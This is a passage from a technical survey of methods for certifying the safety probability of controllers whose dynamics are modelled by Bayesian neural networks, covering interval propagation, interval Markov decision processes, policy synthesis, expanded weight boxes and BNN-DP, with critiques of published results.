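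The certified figures may be too high. The 2021 experiments used a Gaussian posterior from VI, so the bounds depend on how much posterior mass the weight boxes hold. The puck's network has 708 weights and biases. If they are independent, a box of three standard deviations either side of the means holds only 15% of the posterior mass, so an average bound of 0.444 requires much wider boxes or a great many of them. Batten and colleagues later found that the code for the 2020 one-step method overestimated this mass. If the 2021 code has the same error, the correct bounds are lower and the true gaps are wider. The HMC results do not depend on this calculation.

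On a map of the bounds, the method does worst directly behind an obstacle. When Wicker and colleagues placed an obstacle between the puck and the goal, the bound was 0 throughout this area, although simulated trajectories from there reached the goal safely. They attribute this to the lower bound being conservative. Near an obstacle, an output box that touches a single unsafe cell adds nothing to the bound. Trajectories from cells further back must pass through the cells near the obstacle, so zeros there can spread through the area behind it.

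### Posterior, depth and dimension

When Wicker and colleagues repeated the learning and certification in layout v1 with a posterior from VI instead of HMC, the average bound rose from 0.212 to 0.399, while simulated success rose only from 0.789 to 0.832. The VI model had five to ten times less epistemic uncertainty. With a narrower posterior, the sampled networks predict more similar next states, so more of them pass the test together.

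This does not make the VI result the better guarantee. Wicker and colleagues note that VI tends to underestimate uncertainty, and they regard the HMC model as the more conservative description of the system. The VI model's accuracy also depended on the amount of training. After 10 passes through the data, it made large errors over a ten-step prediction. After 50, the accumulated error was still considerable, and the predictions approached the true path only after 250 or more.

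To test the effect of depth, Wicker and colleagues trained BNNs with one, two and three hidden layers of 12 units each. The networks fitted the data about equally well and led to similar policies. With the same cells and number of weight samples, the average bound over half the state space in layout v1 was 0.811 for one layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three.

Some of this decline came from drawing too few samples. Drawing more for the three-layer network raised its average bound to 0.867, and many cells went from a bound of 0 to one above 0.6. The run took only 1.5 times as long. The algorithm counts untested posterior mass as failure, so a low bound can mean that the search stopped early. The comparison at equal sample numbers therefore overstates how much depth itself loosens the bound. The 0.867 is not directly comparable with the figures for one and two layers either, because those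 networks might also have gained from more samples.

The number of state variables is a more serious limit. With 48 variables, even two divisions per variable would give 2⁴⁸ cells, or about 280 trillion. Wicker and colleagues tested versions of the point mass in more than two directions, with up to 48 dimensions, but only over one step. They moved the goal along with the point mass and checked whether each step reached the next intermediate goal, rather than certifying the whole route. They then had to consider only the cells within reach of a single step.

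At 48 dimensions, the one-step bound was about 0.5. The noise cut-off probably accounts for much of the loss. If all 48 dimensions are state variables, it limits the bound to 0.99⁴⁸, or about 0.62, even with every weight accepted. Two steps in a row, each with a bound of about 0.5, would give at most about 0.25.

The 2021 paper includes a similar one-step test for a simulated robot car with 23 state variables and two motor commands. The policy passed if its action did not move the car away from the goal. Drawing more weight samples or widening the weight boxes raised the bound, although Wicker and colleagues warn that boxes that are too wide lower it. For robots with many variables, they also avoided dividing some variables that did not matter for safety, such as the direction of a sensor. This reduces the number of cells, but each propagation must then allow for every value of the undivided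 variables.

### Interval Markov decision processes

As with a single step, an upper bound would help to tell a dangerous cell from a safe one for which the proof failed. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) computes both a lower and an upper bound for neural networks with fixed weights and Gaussian noise. It also divides the states into cells, but keeps more information about where each cell leads.

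A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and gives the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. An interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper limit on each of these probabilities. In the method of Adams and colleagues, every cell is a state, and one further state, which the system cannot leave, represents everything outside the safe region.

To find the limits, they first apply LBP to the network over one cell. This gives upper and lower linear functions, and their values at the corners of the cell are enough to enclose every next state the network can predict before noise is added. They choose coordinates in which the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of landing in a target cell then follows from the same error-function formula as the mass of a weight box, with the network's prediction z as the mean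 and every variance equal to 1. This includes all of the noise, so there is no cut-off and no 4% loss per step. When the predictions lie within a box, the probability is highest where each coordinate of z is as close as possible to the centre of the target cell, and lowest where each is as far away as possible.

For example, suppose that in one dimension the target cell runs from −1 to 1 and the prediction lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability of landing in the target ranges from 0.30, for a prediction of 1.5, to 0.62, for a prediction of 0.5. The method of Wicker and colleagues would widen the prediction by 2.58 on each side, to a box from −2.08 to 4.08. This box extends past the target cell on both sides, so a neighbouring cell with a bound of 0 on either side would reduce the overall bound to 0.

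The limits leave many possible sets of transition probabilities. To obtain a lower bound on success, Adams and colleagues let an imaginary adversary choose the worst set at every step, subject to the limits and to the probabilities adding up to 1. For an upper bound, the adversary chooses the best set. Suppose the limits from cell B are as follows:

| Next state from B | Lower limit | Upper limit |
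|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B again | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Unsafe | 0.05 | 0.20 |

With one step left, the probability of success is between 0.70 and 0.90. With two steps left, the worst choice of probabilities is 0.70 for the goal, 0.20 for the unsafe region and 0.10 for B, which gives 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.77. The best choice gives 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.945. The lower bound rises with the extra step because it includes the chance of staying in B and then reaching the goal. Wicker and colleagues' two-band algorithm leaves out this chance when v_1 is 1.

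Adams and colleagues also use the two bounds to decide where smaller cells are worth the extra computation. They start with a coarse grid and give each cell a score, which is high if the bounds on its probability of success are far apart and so are the bounds on the probability of entering it. They split the highest-scoring cells along the dimension that the network stretches most, then repeat the calculation.

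| Test system | Hidden layers | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, two goals | 3 of 20 units | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car, three variables | 4 of 50 units | About 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Five variables | 5 of 100 units | About 15,000 | 2 hours |

These runs used one laptop processor, whereas the point mass took six hours on 90 cores. The tasks differ too much to compare speeds directly, but varying the cell size clearly reduced the number of cells needed. When the car had to overtake an obstacle, the final grid had about a fifth as many cells as a uniform grid of the smallest cells. The small cells were mostly around the obstacle's corners. With five variables, 15,000 cells correspond to only about seven divisions per variable, yet Adams and colleagues could show for much of the space that the system would almost always or almost never succeed under the chosen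 policy.

Adams and colleagues' model differs from a BNN mainly in using only the most likely weights, so their bounds include noise but no uncertainty about the dynamics. In principle, the approach extends to an HMC posterior if the model redraws its weights at every step. Averaging the bounds for each sampled weight vector would then give sound bounds for the BNN. With 500 weight vectors, this would take 500 times as many propagations.

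Interval Markov decision processes can also give loose bounds. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) considers systems whose noise distribution must be learned from samples. There, a useful lower bound on the probability of entering a cell requires the set of possible next states to be smaller than the cell. This is uncommon unless the system contracts within one step and the grid is aligned with the motion. The point mass doesn't meet this requirement either, because each 0.02-wide cell spreads over 0.048 in one step. If the next states straddle four cells, the lower bound for each cell may be 0 even though the system is certain to land in one of the four. The paper therefore also bounds the probability of landing in groups of cells. With Gaussian noise of known size, the lower bounds are always above 0, but they can be very small when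 the cells are narrow compared with the spread of the predictions.

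## Changing the policy and the model to raise the bound

A certified probability depends on the policy and the model as well as on the method used to compute it. An engineer can therefore raise the bound by choosing actions whose outcomes are easier to bound, or by fitting a BNN for which interval propagation gives tighter intervals.

### Choosing the action with the highest bound

In the backward recursion, a cell's bound depends only on the action in that cell and on the next step's bounds, which the algorithm has already computed. Finding the best action for each cell is therefore a small, separate problem, and dynamic programming solves these problems one step at a time from the horizon back to the start. The resulting policy, which Wicker and colleagues call maximally certified, can assign different actions to the same cell at different steps.

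For the point mass, the algorithm tries 100 force vectors spread evenly over the permitted range. For each one, it draws 250 weight vectors from the posterior, propagates the cell through each network and looks up the lowest bound among the cells that the output box touches. It then chooses the force with the highest average over the 250 networks. Suppose that, with a gentle push, the lowest bound is 0.9 under 80% of the networks, but the box touches an unsafe cell, which has a bound of 0, under the rest. The average is 0.72, so the algorithm would choose a harder push if its lowest bound were 0.8 under every network.

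The recursion gives a valid lower bound for any policy, so the bound still holds if a coarse set of actions or an unlucky draw produces a worse policy. With a Gaussian posterior, however, the average over 250 draws is only an estimate, and picking the highest of 100 estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance. A guarantee then requires a second calculation for the chosen action, using weight boxes.

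The policy with the highest lower bound may not be the safest. If one action succeeds with probability 0.95 but has a lower bound of 0.60, and another succeeds with probability 0.90 but has a lower bound of 0.85, the algorithm chooses the second, even though it is less likely to succeed.

Synthesis for the point mass took about 8 hours, compared with 6 for certifying a given policy on the same machine. But the number of candidate actions grows exponentially with the number of motors. Ten values for each of two forces make 100 actions, and ten for each of six motors would make a million.

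For larger action spaces, Wicker and colleagues train a small neural policy for each step. The number of weight vectors that pass a test usually stays the same when the policy changes slightly, so it is a poor objective for gradient descent. Their objective instead uses distances, favouring predicted states that are close to cells with a high bound (weight 0.25) and far from cells with a low one (weight 0.75). It takes the worst value over a small neighbourhood of each training state, which interval propagation can bound with a differentiable formula. Gradient descent may stop at a local optimum, so the resulting policy's bound may be far below the highest possible.

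### Results for the point mass, the car and the hovercraft

The table compares the learned policies for the three obstacle layouts with those from dynamic programming. The last column is the average bound divided by the coverage.

| Layout | Policy | Simulated success | Coverage | Average bound | Average over covered cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Learned | 0.789 | 0.639 | 0.212 | 0.33 |
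| v1 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.808 | 0.789 | 0.98 |
| v2 | Learned | 0.805 | 0.484 | 0.192 | 0.40 |
| v2 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.624 | 0.597 | 0.96 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.193 | 0.189 | 0.98 |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.910 | 0.710 | 0.78 |

The average bound more than tripled in every layout. In v1 and v2, most of the gain came from higher bounds in cells that already had some guarantee. In Zigzag, the gain came entirely from covering more cells. The average bound over covered cells fell there, probably because the newly covered cells are harder to certify.

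The 0.98 for v1, like the earlier figure for Zigzag, exceeds the noise limit of 0.96. It would require about a third of all cells to lie inside the goal, so the published bounds probably leave out the noise factor. If so, the synthesised policies are still much easier to certify than the learned ones, but the bounds are too high for the noisy model.

Synthesis also reduced the difference between the bounds obtained with the two posteriors. In v1, the learned policy's average bound was nearly twice as high with VI as with HMC. With the synthesised policies, the average was 0.762 for VI and 0.789 for HMC. This is probably because the algorithm can choose actions for which the sampled networks make similar predictions, even when the posterior is wide elsewhere.

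In the 2021 experiments, Wicker and colleagues started from neural policies trained on reward and improved them by gradient descent.

| System | Success before | Success after | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.738 | 0.986 | 0.444 | 0.960 |
| Car | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.855 |
| Hovercraft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.971 |

The gap between simulation and bound fell from about 0.3 to 0.03 for the puck and the hovercraft, but only from 0.21 to 0.15 for the car on its zigzag course. The hovercraft's bound exceeds 0.96, the most the noise factor allows with four state variables. All three bounds depend on weight-box masses that may be too high.

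### Safer behaviour or easier certification

A lower bound can rise because the policy has become safer or because the bound has moved closer to the true probability. These two effects can be roughly separated in the 2021 results because the simulations and the bounds cover the same starting states. The puck's success rate rose by 0.25 and its bound by 0.52, so about half of the bound's increase came from safer behaviour. Wicker and colleagues trace this part of the increase to a fault in the original policy, which in some states did not push the puck hard enough in one direction.

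The car and the hovercraft had already succeeded in all 100 simulations, so their behaviour could get almost no safer. The hovercraft's bound still rose by 0.30, and nearly all of that gain must come from the method being able to certify the policy more easily.

The same division is not possible for the 2023 results, because their bounds are averages over the whole state space. Wicker and colleagues attribute the higher success rate to the different objectives. The learned policy's reward only discourages closeness to obstacles, so the policy can accept some risk in exchange for faster progress. The synthesised policy gets no credit for a weight vector that might lead into an obstacle. The paper describes the simulations in one place as runs on the BNN and in another as runs in the real environment, so it is unclear how much the success rates show about the real dynamics.

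Simulating both policies from cells throughout the state space would better show whether the new policy is safer. An upper bound on the old policy's probability of success would be stronger evidence. If the old policy succeeded with probability at most 0.6 from some cell and the new one with probability at least 0.8, the new policy would certainly be safer there under the model.

A policy is easier to certify if it keeps the cart away from obstacles, because the output boxes are then less likely to touch an unsafe cell. Keeping the cart where the sampled networks agree, usually where there are more training data, also helps because the boxes are narrower there. Both behaviours could also protect a real cart against errors in the model, although none of these experiments tests that.

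### Training a BNN with interval bounds

Changing the policy leaves the BNN as it was. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, instead change the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that scores how well a weight vector fits the data. Their robust likelihood scores each weight vector by its worst prediction for inputs near a training point. For a single real-valued output with noise variance Σ, it is

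p(y | x, w) = exp( −max[ (f_max − y)², (f_min − y)² ] / 2Σ ) / √(2πΣ)

where y is the recorded output, and f_max and f_min are the network's largest and smallest outputs within a chosen distance of x. The exact extremes are too costly to compute, so IBP supplies outer limits for them, which can only lower the likelihood. Each calculation concerns one sampled weight vector, so the ordinary IBP rules for fixed weights are enough. The formula is differentiable, and the method works with both VI and HMC.

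Suppose the recorded next position of a cart is 1.10. Network A predicts exactly 1.10, but IBP bounds its output between 0.90 and 1.30 for nearby states. Network B predicts 1.12, with bounds of 1.00 and 1.24. The ordinary likelihood is higher for A because its prediction matches the recorded position. The robust likelihood uses the largest error within the bounds, which is 0.20 for A and 0.14 for B, so it is higher for B. This moves the posterior towards weights with tighter bounds.

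Wicker and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, giving the original image a weight of 0.25 and the worst nearby image 0.75. For handwritten digits, they allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1 and measured the share of test images for which IBP could prove that no such change alters the predicted digit. The share was zero with ordinary training and with training on adversarial attacks, even though the adversarially trained networks resisted about 80% of the attacks in the test. Training with IBP gave similar resistance to attacks, and its main benefit, as with the hovercraft, was to raise the provable share, here to as much as 75%.

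On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the provable share reached about 50% for changes of 1/255 per pixel. The average size of change that a separate method could certify roughly doubled. The networks trained with IBP also became less confident on images from unrelated data sets, which would be useful in a dynamics model when it is applied to unfamiliar states.

The paper's experiments included no dynamics model, and the method may not transfer directly. A picture of a seven is still a seven when its pixels change slightly, but a cart's next position should change with its present state. The robust likelihood penalises this real variation in the same way as looseness in the bounds, so it could favour networks whose predictions change too little with the state. Penalising only the excess width might avoid this, but would require an estimate of the true range. Any guarantee would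 apply to the new posterior, which may predict less accurately than the old one.

### Uncertainty only in the last layer

A more drastic change to the model is to give every layer except the last ordinary, fixed weights. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, use the form

x(k+1) = x(k) + Wᵀφ(x(k)) + v(k)

where φ is a network with fixed weights, whose outputs are called features, and the last-layer weights W have a Gaussian distribution. In a controlled system, the action is a further input to φ.

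This structure should simplify interval analysis considerably, although that is an inference from the equation, since Brunzema and colleagues computed no interval bounds. The first benefit is that the hidden layers need no weight intervals. The second is that the output is linear in W. If column j of W has mean μ_j and covariance Σ_j, the predicted change in state variable j from a known state x is exactly Gaussian, with

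mean μ_jᵀφ(x) and variance φ(x)ᵀΣ_jφ(x)

before noise. The uncertainty in all the weights of a column therefore reduces to a single variance. In a last-layer model with four state variables, intervals of three standard deviations around the four predicted changes hold 98.9% of the probability, however many weights there are, compared with about 22% for a box of that size around 554 separate weights.

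For a whole cell, interval propagation would first bound the features, then bound the mean and variance over all feature values within those bounds. The error-function formula would then bound the probability of landing in each target cell, as in the interval Markov decision processes of Adams and colleagues. This method averages over the weights at every step, so it suits models whose weights are redrawn at each step.

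If the weights are drawn once per trajectory, one set of weights has to cover the whole trajectory. An ellipsoid fits a Gaussian distribution better than a box does. For one output with 50 equally uncertain, independent weights and 50 equal features, an ellipsoid that holds 95% of the distribution gives a range just over a third as wide as a box that holds 95%. In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) plan with confidence sets for last-layer weights, assuming that unknown properties such as a payload's mass stay constant throughout an episode. Their trajectories must be safe for every weight vector in the set, so the guarantee covers all time steps together.

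The fixed layers can still make the bounds loose. Brunzema and colleagues' model predicts the change in the state, so plain IBP would run into the dependency problem, which linear bounds would reduce.

The closest experimental test is in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023). The model is a fixed network followed by a Gaussian process, and the method bounds each cell's features, mean, variance and transition probabilities in that order. For a car with three state variables, bounding the Gaussian process took 8.8 minutes, compared with 4,866 for a Gaussian process without the network. Computing linear bounds for the network took another 419 minutes, and those bounds were the main source of looseness. After splitting the least certain cells twice, the algorithm could guarantee success with probability at least 0.95 from 43% of the state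 space, compared with 37% for the plain Gaussian process.

The fixed layers can also make the predicted uncertainty too small. For one action in a two-variable system, only 21% of Reed and colleagues' predictions were within two standard deviations of the true value, when about 95% should have been. Adding a layer or changing the training settings corrected this, but a sound bound on the original model would not have revealed the problem.

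### Training on many-step predictions

Brunzema and colleagues mainly investigate how to train a last-layer model for long predictions. The usual objective scores one-step predictions made from recorded states, so training never includes the states that the model's own errors lead to. Their objective that worked best on real data draws W once, feeds the model's predictions back to it for 40 steps and compares each prediction with the recorded trajectory. The comparison uses the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a predicted distribution with the observed value. Large errors raise this score roughly in proportion to their size, whereas the usual Gaussian objective squares them.

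The objectives were tested on recordings from the Mini Wheelbot, a real balancing unicycle robot. The table gives median errors, and those in the last two columns are measured over a 100-step prediction.

| Training objective | One-step squared error | Error at step 100 | Cumulative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step likelihood | 0.005 | 0.371 | 12.69 |
| Ranked score, from recorded states | 0.005 | 0.200 | 7.79 |
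| Ranked score, from the model's own predictions | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.86 |

Training on the model's own predictions doubled the one-step error but reduced the error at step 100 by a factor of almost 18. Predictions remained stable for up to 700 steps. Training took about 4 minutes instead of 1.4.

A more accurate model does not necessarily give tighter interval bounds. The boxes for the shrinking rotation grew without limit even though the model was exact. A model trained on its own predictions may damp small errors more strongly, which could tighten the bounds, but testing this would require propagating boxes through the model.

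The new objective also changes the meaning of a certified probability. Because it replaces the likelihood with a different score, the distribution of W no longer approximates the usual Bayesian posterior. Brunzema and colleagues treat the strength of the pull towards the prior as a tunable setting, and recommend choosing it on separate data when coverage matters. On several simulated systems, their model's predicted ranges contained the true trajectories less often than a competing method's did. If the ranges are too narrow, a probability certified from them can be too high for the real robot.

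## Two ways to tighten a single step

Because the backward recursion multiplies one-step bounds, a modest improvement in each one compounds over the horizon. Raising the share of the posterior in the accepted weight boxes from 90% to 95% would triple the limit on a twenty-step bound, from 0.12 to 0.36 in the noise-free case. One way to tighten the one-step bound is to find larger safe weight boxes. Another is to average over the weights one layer at a time, which requires no weight boxes but bounds the mean prediction instead of P_safe. The papers that introduced these methods tested them on single predictions, mostly for images.

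### Growing a weight box until the check fails

The original sampling method fixes the size of its weight boxes in advance, whereas Batten and colleagues adapt the size to each case. Their Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box that extends a small number λ of posterior standard deviations on either side of it. If LBP proves the box safe, PIE tries 2λ, then 3λ and so on, and keeps the last box that passed.

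Their second algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), stretches the box unevenly. It first calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the margin of safety. If raising a weight would reduce the margin, the box in round j extends jλ standard deviations upwards and jλ(1 + ρ) downwards, where ρ is a chosen factor. If lowering the weight would reduce the margin, the two distances are swapped. Small changes to a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU unit don't affect the margin, so GIE uses the longer distance in both directions.

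Batten and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two weights:

f(x) = ReLU(w₂ ReLU(w₁x))

The two weights have independent Gaussian posteriors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input is 1, and the output must not exceed 1. A pair of weights is unsafe only if both are positive and their product is above 1, so P_safe is 0.948. Suppose the draw is (0.5, 0.5), λ is 0.25 and ρ is 1. The table gives the interval for each weight and the posterior mass of the box.

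| Method | Interval for each weight | Highest output | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.56 | 3.1% |
| PIE | 0 to 1 | 1 | 11.7% |
| GIE | −0.5 to 1 | 1 | 28.4% |

PIE and GIE both stop after the second round because a third would raise the upper ends to 1.25 and the output to 1.56. GIE covers more because it extends further down, where the output is smaller.

For the same draws and the same λ, PIE covers at least as much of the posterior as fixed boxes do, because it starts with the fixed box and replaces it only with larger boxes that contain it. The calculated bound could still be lower if the larger boxes overlap enough for a simplified overlap correction to subtract too much.

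Batten and colleagues state the same result for GIE and call the proof similar, but the two-weight network is a counterexample. Suppose the draw is (−0.5, 1.5), with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1. The fixed box has w₁ between −1 and 0, so the output is always 0 and the box passes, adding 4.6% to the mass. Both gradients are zero at this draw, so GIE's first box stretches in both directions along each weight and reaches w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2.5. The output there is 1.25, so the box fails and GIE adds nothing. A smaller λ would avoid the problem for this draw.

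### Results on handwritten digits and photographs

Batten and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They gave every method the same number of LBP calls per image and used a search to tune the size of the fixed boxes. The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe, in percent. "1 × 128" means one hidden layer of 128 units.

| Network | Change per pixel | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
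|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST, 1 × 256 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| MNIST, 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1024 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, 2 × 50 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| MNIST, 2 × 150 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
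| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 35.6 |

The bounds are up to 40% tighter according to the abstract, but the largest gain in these results is 32.4 percentage points, for the first network. The bound for the 512-unit network more than tripled. The CIFAR-10 test allowed no change to the image, so its bounds cover only uncertainty in the weights. Only the last three layers of that network are Bayesian.

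Run times appear only as relative figures. Calculating the gradients added between 0.2% and 3.3%, with the smallest increase for the largest digit network.

Adapting the box matters so much because the networks have so many weights. The network with 256 hidden units has about 203,500 weights and biases. On average, a box that extends six standard deviations either side of a random draw holds about 1% of the posterior, while one that extends seven holds 86% and one that extends eight holds 99.7%. A box slightly too small is therefore nearly useless, and the right size varies between images. This fits two of the paper's observations. PIE needed about eight rounds before its bounds became useful and at most 13 to reach their peak on the digit networks. For the 256-unit network, 89.1% of correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%.

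The gradient matters most for images in between. For one CIFAR-10 image, the bound was 36.5% without uneven stretching and 97.8% with ρ = 0.2.

PIE could replace the fixed boxes in the backward recursion without changing the recursion's proof, because the recursion also only checks whether each box passes a test. GIE would need more work because it requires a safety margin with a gradient, and the recursion instead looks up the lowest value among the cells that an output box touches. The distance to the nearest low-valued cell might serve as that margin. Neither method would help with an HMC posterior, because its boxes have zero width.

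If the weights are drawn once per trajectory, PIE could instead grow a box of weights until propagation over the whole horizon fails, although loose bounds from forward propagation would limit its size. These uses are inferences from the algorithms, since Batten and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

### Bounding the mean prediction

BNN predictions usually average over the posterior, so an engineer may need bounds on the mean output for every input in a set T rather than a bound on P_safe.

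Weight boxes can provide these limits. Wicker and colleagues multiply the mass of each box by the worst output within it, add the results, and assign the worst possible output to the mass outside the boxes. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the predicted probability of some class is at least 0.8 throughout them. The mean probability is then at least 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. A predicted position or velocity usually has no worst possible value, so even a tiny uncovered mass leaves the mean without a finite limit.

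*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) avoids the uncovered mass by truncating the posterior, usually at three standard deviations for each weight. It then uses Lagrangian duality, which replaces the constraints in an optimisation problem with penalties. Here the constraints require the distribution of values in each layer to follow from the distribution in the layer before. Replacing them with penalties, which are functions of a layer's values, splits the problem into a separate maximisation for each layer. Any choice of penalty functions gives a valid upper bound, and the best choice gives the exact maximum when the target is a mean.

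In practice, they use linear penalty functions because these are easier to optimise. They measured the share of the first 500 MNIST test images that they could certify as robust under the truncated posterior. For the networks with one hidden layer, this share rose from 60–67% with LBP to 75–77% with the new method. For the largest network with two hidden layers, it rose only from 39.4% to 42.4%. Each calculation took about 16 seconds with LBP and over 500 seconds longer with the new method.

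Because of the truncation, these bounds do not hold for the original BNN. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023) point out in *BNN-DP* that, for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, a weight box of three standard deviations contains only 0.1% of the posterior. The truncated network is more similar to the original than this figure suggests, because truncation at three standard deviations reduces each weight's spread by only about 1%. The two networks' mean predictions may therefore be close, but the bound does not account for the difference between them.

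### One layer at a time

BNN-DP treats the network as a random process whose state is the values in the current layer. Each layer's weights move this state to the next layer, just as a dynamics model moves a cart to its next position. The method then uses dynamic programming to work backwards from the output.

Let z be the list of values in a layer, with an extra 1 for the bias, and let W_k be the random weights that follow layer k. With K hidden layers, the recursion is

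V_K(z) = E[ W_K z ]
V_{k−1}(z) = E[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1} z) ) ]

V_k(z) is the mean final output when the values in layer k are z. At the input layer, V_0(x) is therefore the network's mean prediction from x. The formula requires the weights in different layers to be independent, as they are in most VI posteriors. V_k is also the ideal penalty function in the method of Berrada and colleagues, but BNN-DP approximates it directly instead of searching for it.

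One layer shows how the approximation works. For a known z, the value of a unit before ReLU is a sum of Gaussian weights times fixed numbers, so it is exactly Gaussian. If its mean is m and its standard deviation is r, the mean after ReLU is

g(m, r) = m Φ(m/r) + r e^(−m²/(2r²)) / √(2π)

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below a. Suppose a unit has one weight with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, a fixed bias of −1, and an input between 0 and 2.

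| Input | Mean before ReLU | Standard deviation | Mean after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.199 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.083 |

Adams and colleagues prove that the mean after ReLU is a convex function of the input, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Any tangent therefore lies below it, and the line between its end points lies above it. Taking the tangent at 1 gives

0.699z − 0.5 ≤ mean after ReLU ≤ 0.542z

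With many inputs, finding the upper limit this way would require checking too many corners, so the method first bounds m and r, then bounds g as a function of those two numbers.

If V_k is linear, these limits carry over directly to V_{k−1}, because the mean of a linear function depends only on the means of its inputs. Unlike methods that use weight boxes, BNN-DP averages over the weights before it searches for the worst input. A box of three standard deviations around the weight above contains values up to 2.5, so the unit's output can reach 4, even though its mean never exceeds 1.083.

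### Why the weights can be unbounded

In a deeper network, V_k is curved, and Gaussian weights can make a hidden layer's values arbitrarily far from zero. A single linear function would be a loose bound over such a range. BNN-DP therefore divides the possible values into a main box, which contains almost all of the probability, and the region outside it. It can also divide the main box into smaller ones. Each piece has its own linear bounds on V_k, so the overall bounds are piecewise linear.

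Each piece contributes to the mean its constant term times the probability of landing there, plus its slope times the part of the input's mean that comes from that piece. The error-function formula gives the probability. The second term is finite even for an unbounded piece, because Gaussian probabilities fall much faster than a linear function grows. For example, if a unit's value has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, all values above 4 together add only 0.006 to its mean. Adams and colleagues prove a simpler limit that is sound but may be very loose. In this case it gives 0.90.

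The work needed for the basic calculation grows polynomially with the number of layers and units, but if the main boxes are cut finely, it can grow exponentially with the number of units. In almost all of the experiments, two regions per hidden layer were enough.

### The robot arm and the image sets

The data set closest to a dynamics model is Kin8nm, which contains readings from a robot arm with eight links. Adams and colleagues measured the distance between the upper and lower limits on the mean prediction, averaged over 100 test points. The comparison method used a posterior truncated at three standard deviations. The input radius is how far each input could vary in either direction.

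| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Input radius | BNN-DP | Berrada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.01 | 0.040 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.001 | 0.070 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.0005 | 0.348 | 59,305 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21,877,545 |

BNN-DP took an average of 13.2 seconds per calculation, compared with 7.6 for the other method, but it gave much narrower ranges and covered the whole posterior. Some of the comparison figures look unreliable, because for two of the three-layer networks, truncating at five standard deviations gave a narrower range than truncating at three. Allowing a wider range of weights should not tighten a fully optimised bound.

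Adams and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the order of averaging. They say the earlier method uses the worst combination of weights in every layer, so a wide posterior loosens its bounds. With one hidden layer, BNN-DP's range hardly depended on the number of units or the spread of the posterior.

For images, they measured the largest change per pixel that each method could prove harmless. With one hidden layer of 512 units on MNIST, this was 0.0131 for BNN-DP and 0.0073 for the method of Berrada and colleagues. With three layers of 64 units, the values were 0.0032 and 0.0016, respectively. BNN-DP was also much faster on these tasks, partly because it uses simple intervals in the final step, which converts scores into class probabilities.

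Convolutional networks gave the opposite result. On CIFAR-10, a network with two convolutional layers had a certified radius of 0.00007 with BNN-DP and 0.00010 with the truncated posterior. The two radii describe different distributions, so the larger one is not a better guarantee for the original BNN. BNN-DP took 1.8 seconds on the CIFAR-10 networks, compared with about 200 seconds for the truncated-posterior method.

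### Why a mean cannot be fed back

A bound on the mean next state is not a valid input for the next step. Suppose the present state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model predicts ReLU(x) as the next state. The mean present state is 0, and ReLU(0) is 0, but the mean next state is 0.5. Even propagating a box from −0.1 to 0.1 around the present mean would give an upper bound of 0.1 on the next mean, which is too low.

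If the weights are redrawn at each step, the recursion should still apply when it covers all the steps at once. Twenty steps of a dynamics model with one hidden layer form a single network with twenty hidden layers, not counting the policy's. Each step draws its weights independently, as the recursion requires. Gaussian noise can enter as a random bias, and a neural policy as extra layers with fixed weights. This is an inference from the formulas. *BNN-DP* tests only single passes through a network.

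The robot-arm results suggest that the bounds would loosen quickly. With 256 units per layer, the output range was about twice as wide as the input range for one hidden layer, 480 times as wide for two and 69,000 times as wide for three. The networks were trained separately, so these figures are not a prediction of the growth in an unrolled model, but twenty layers would probably need much finer pieces.

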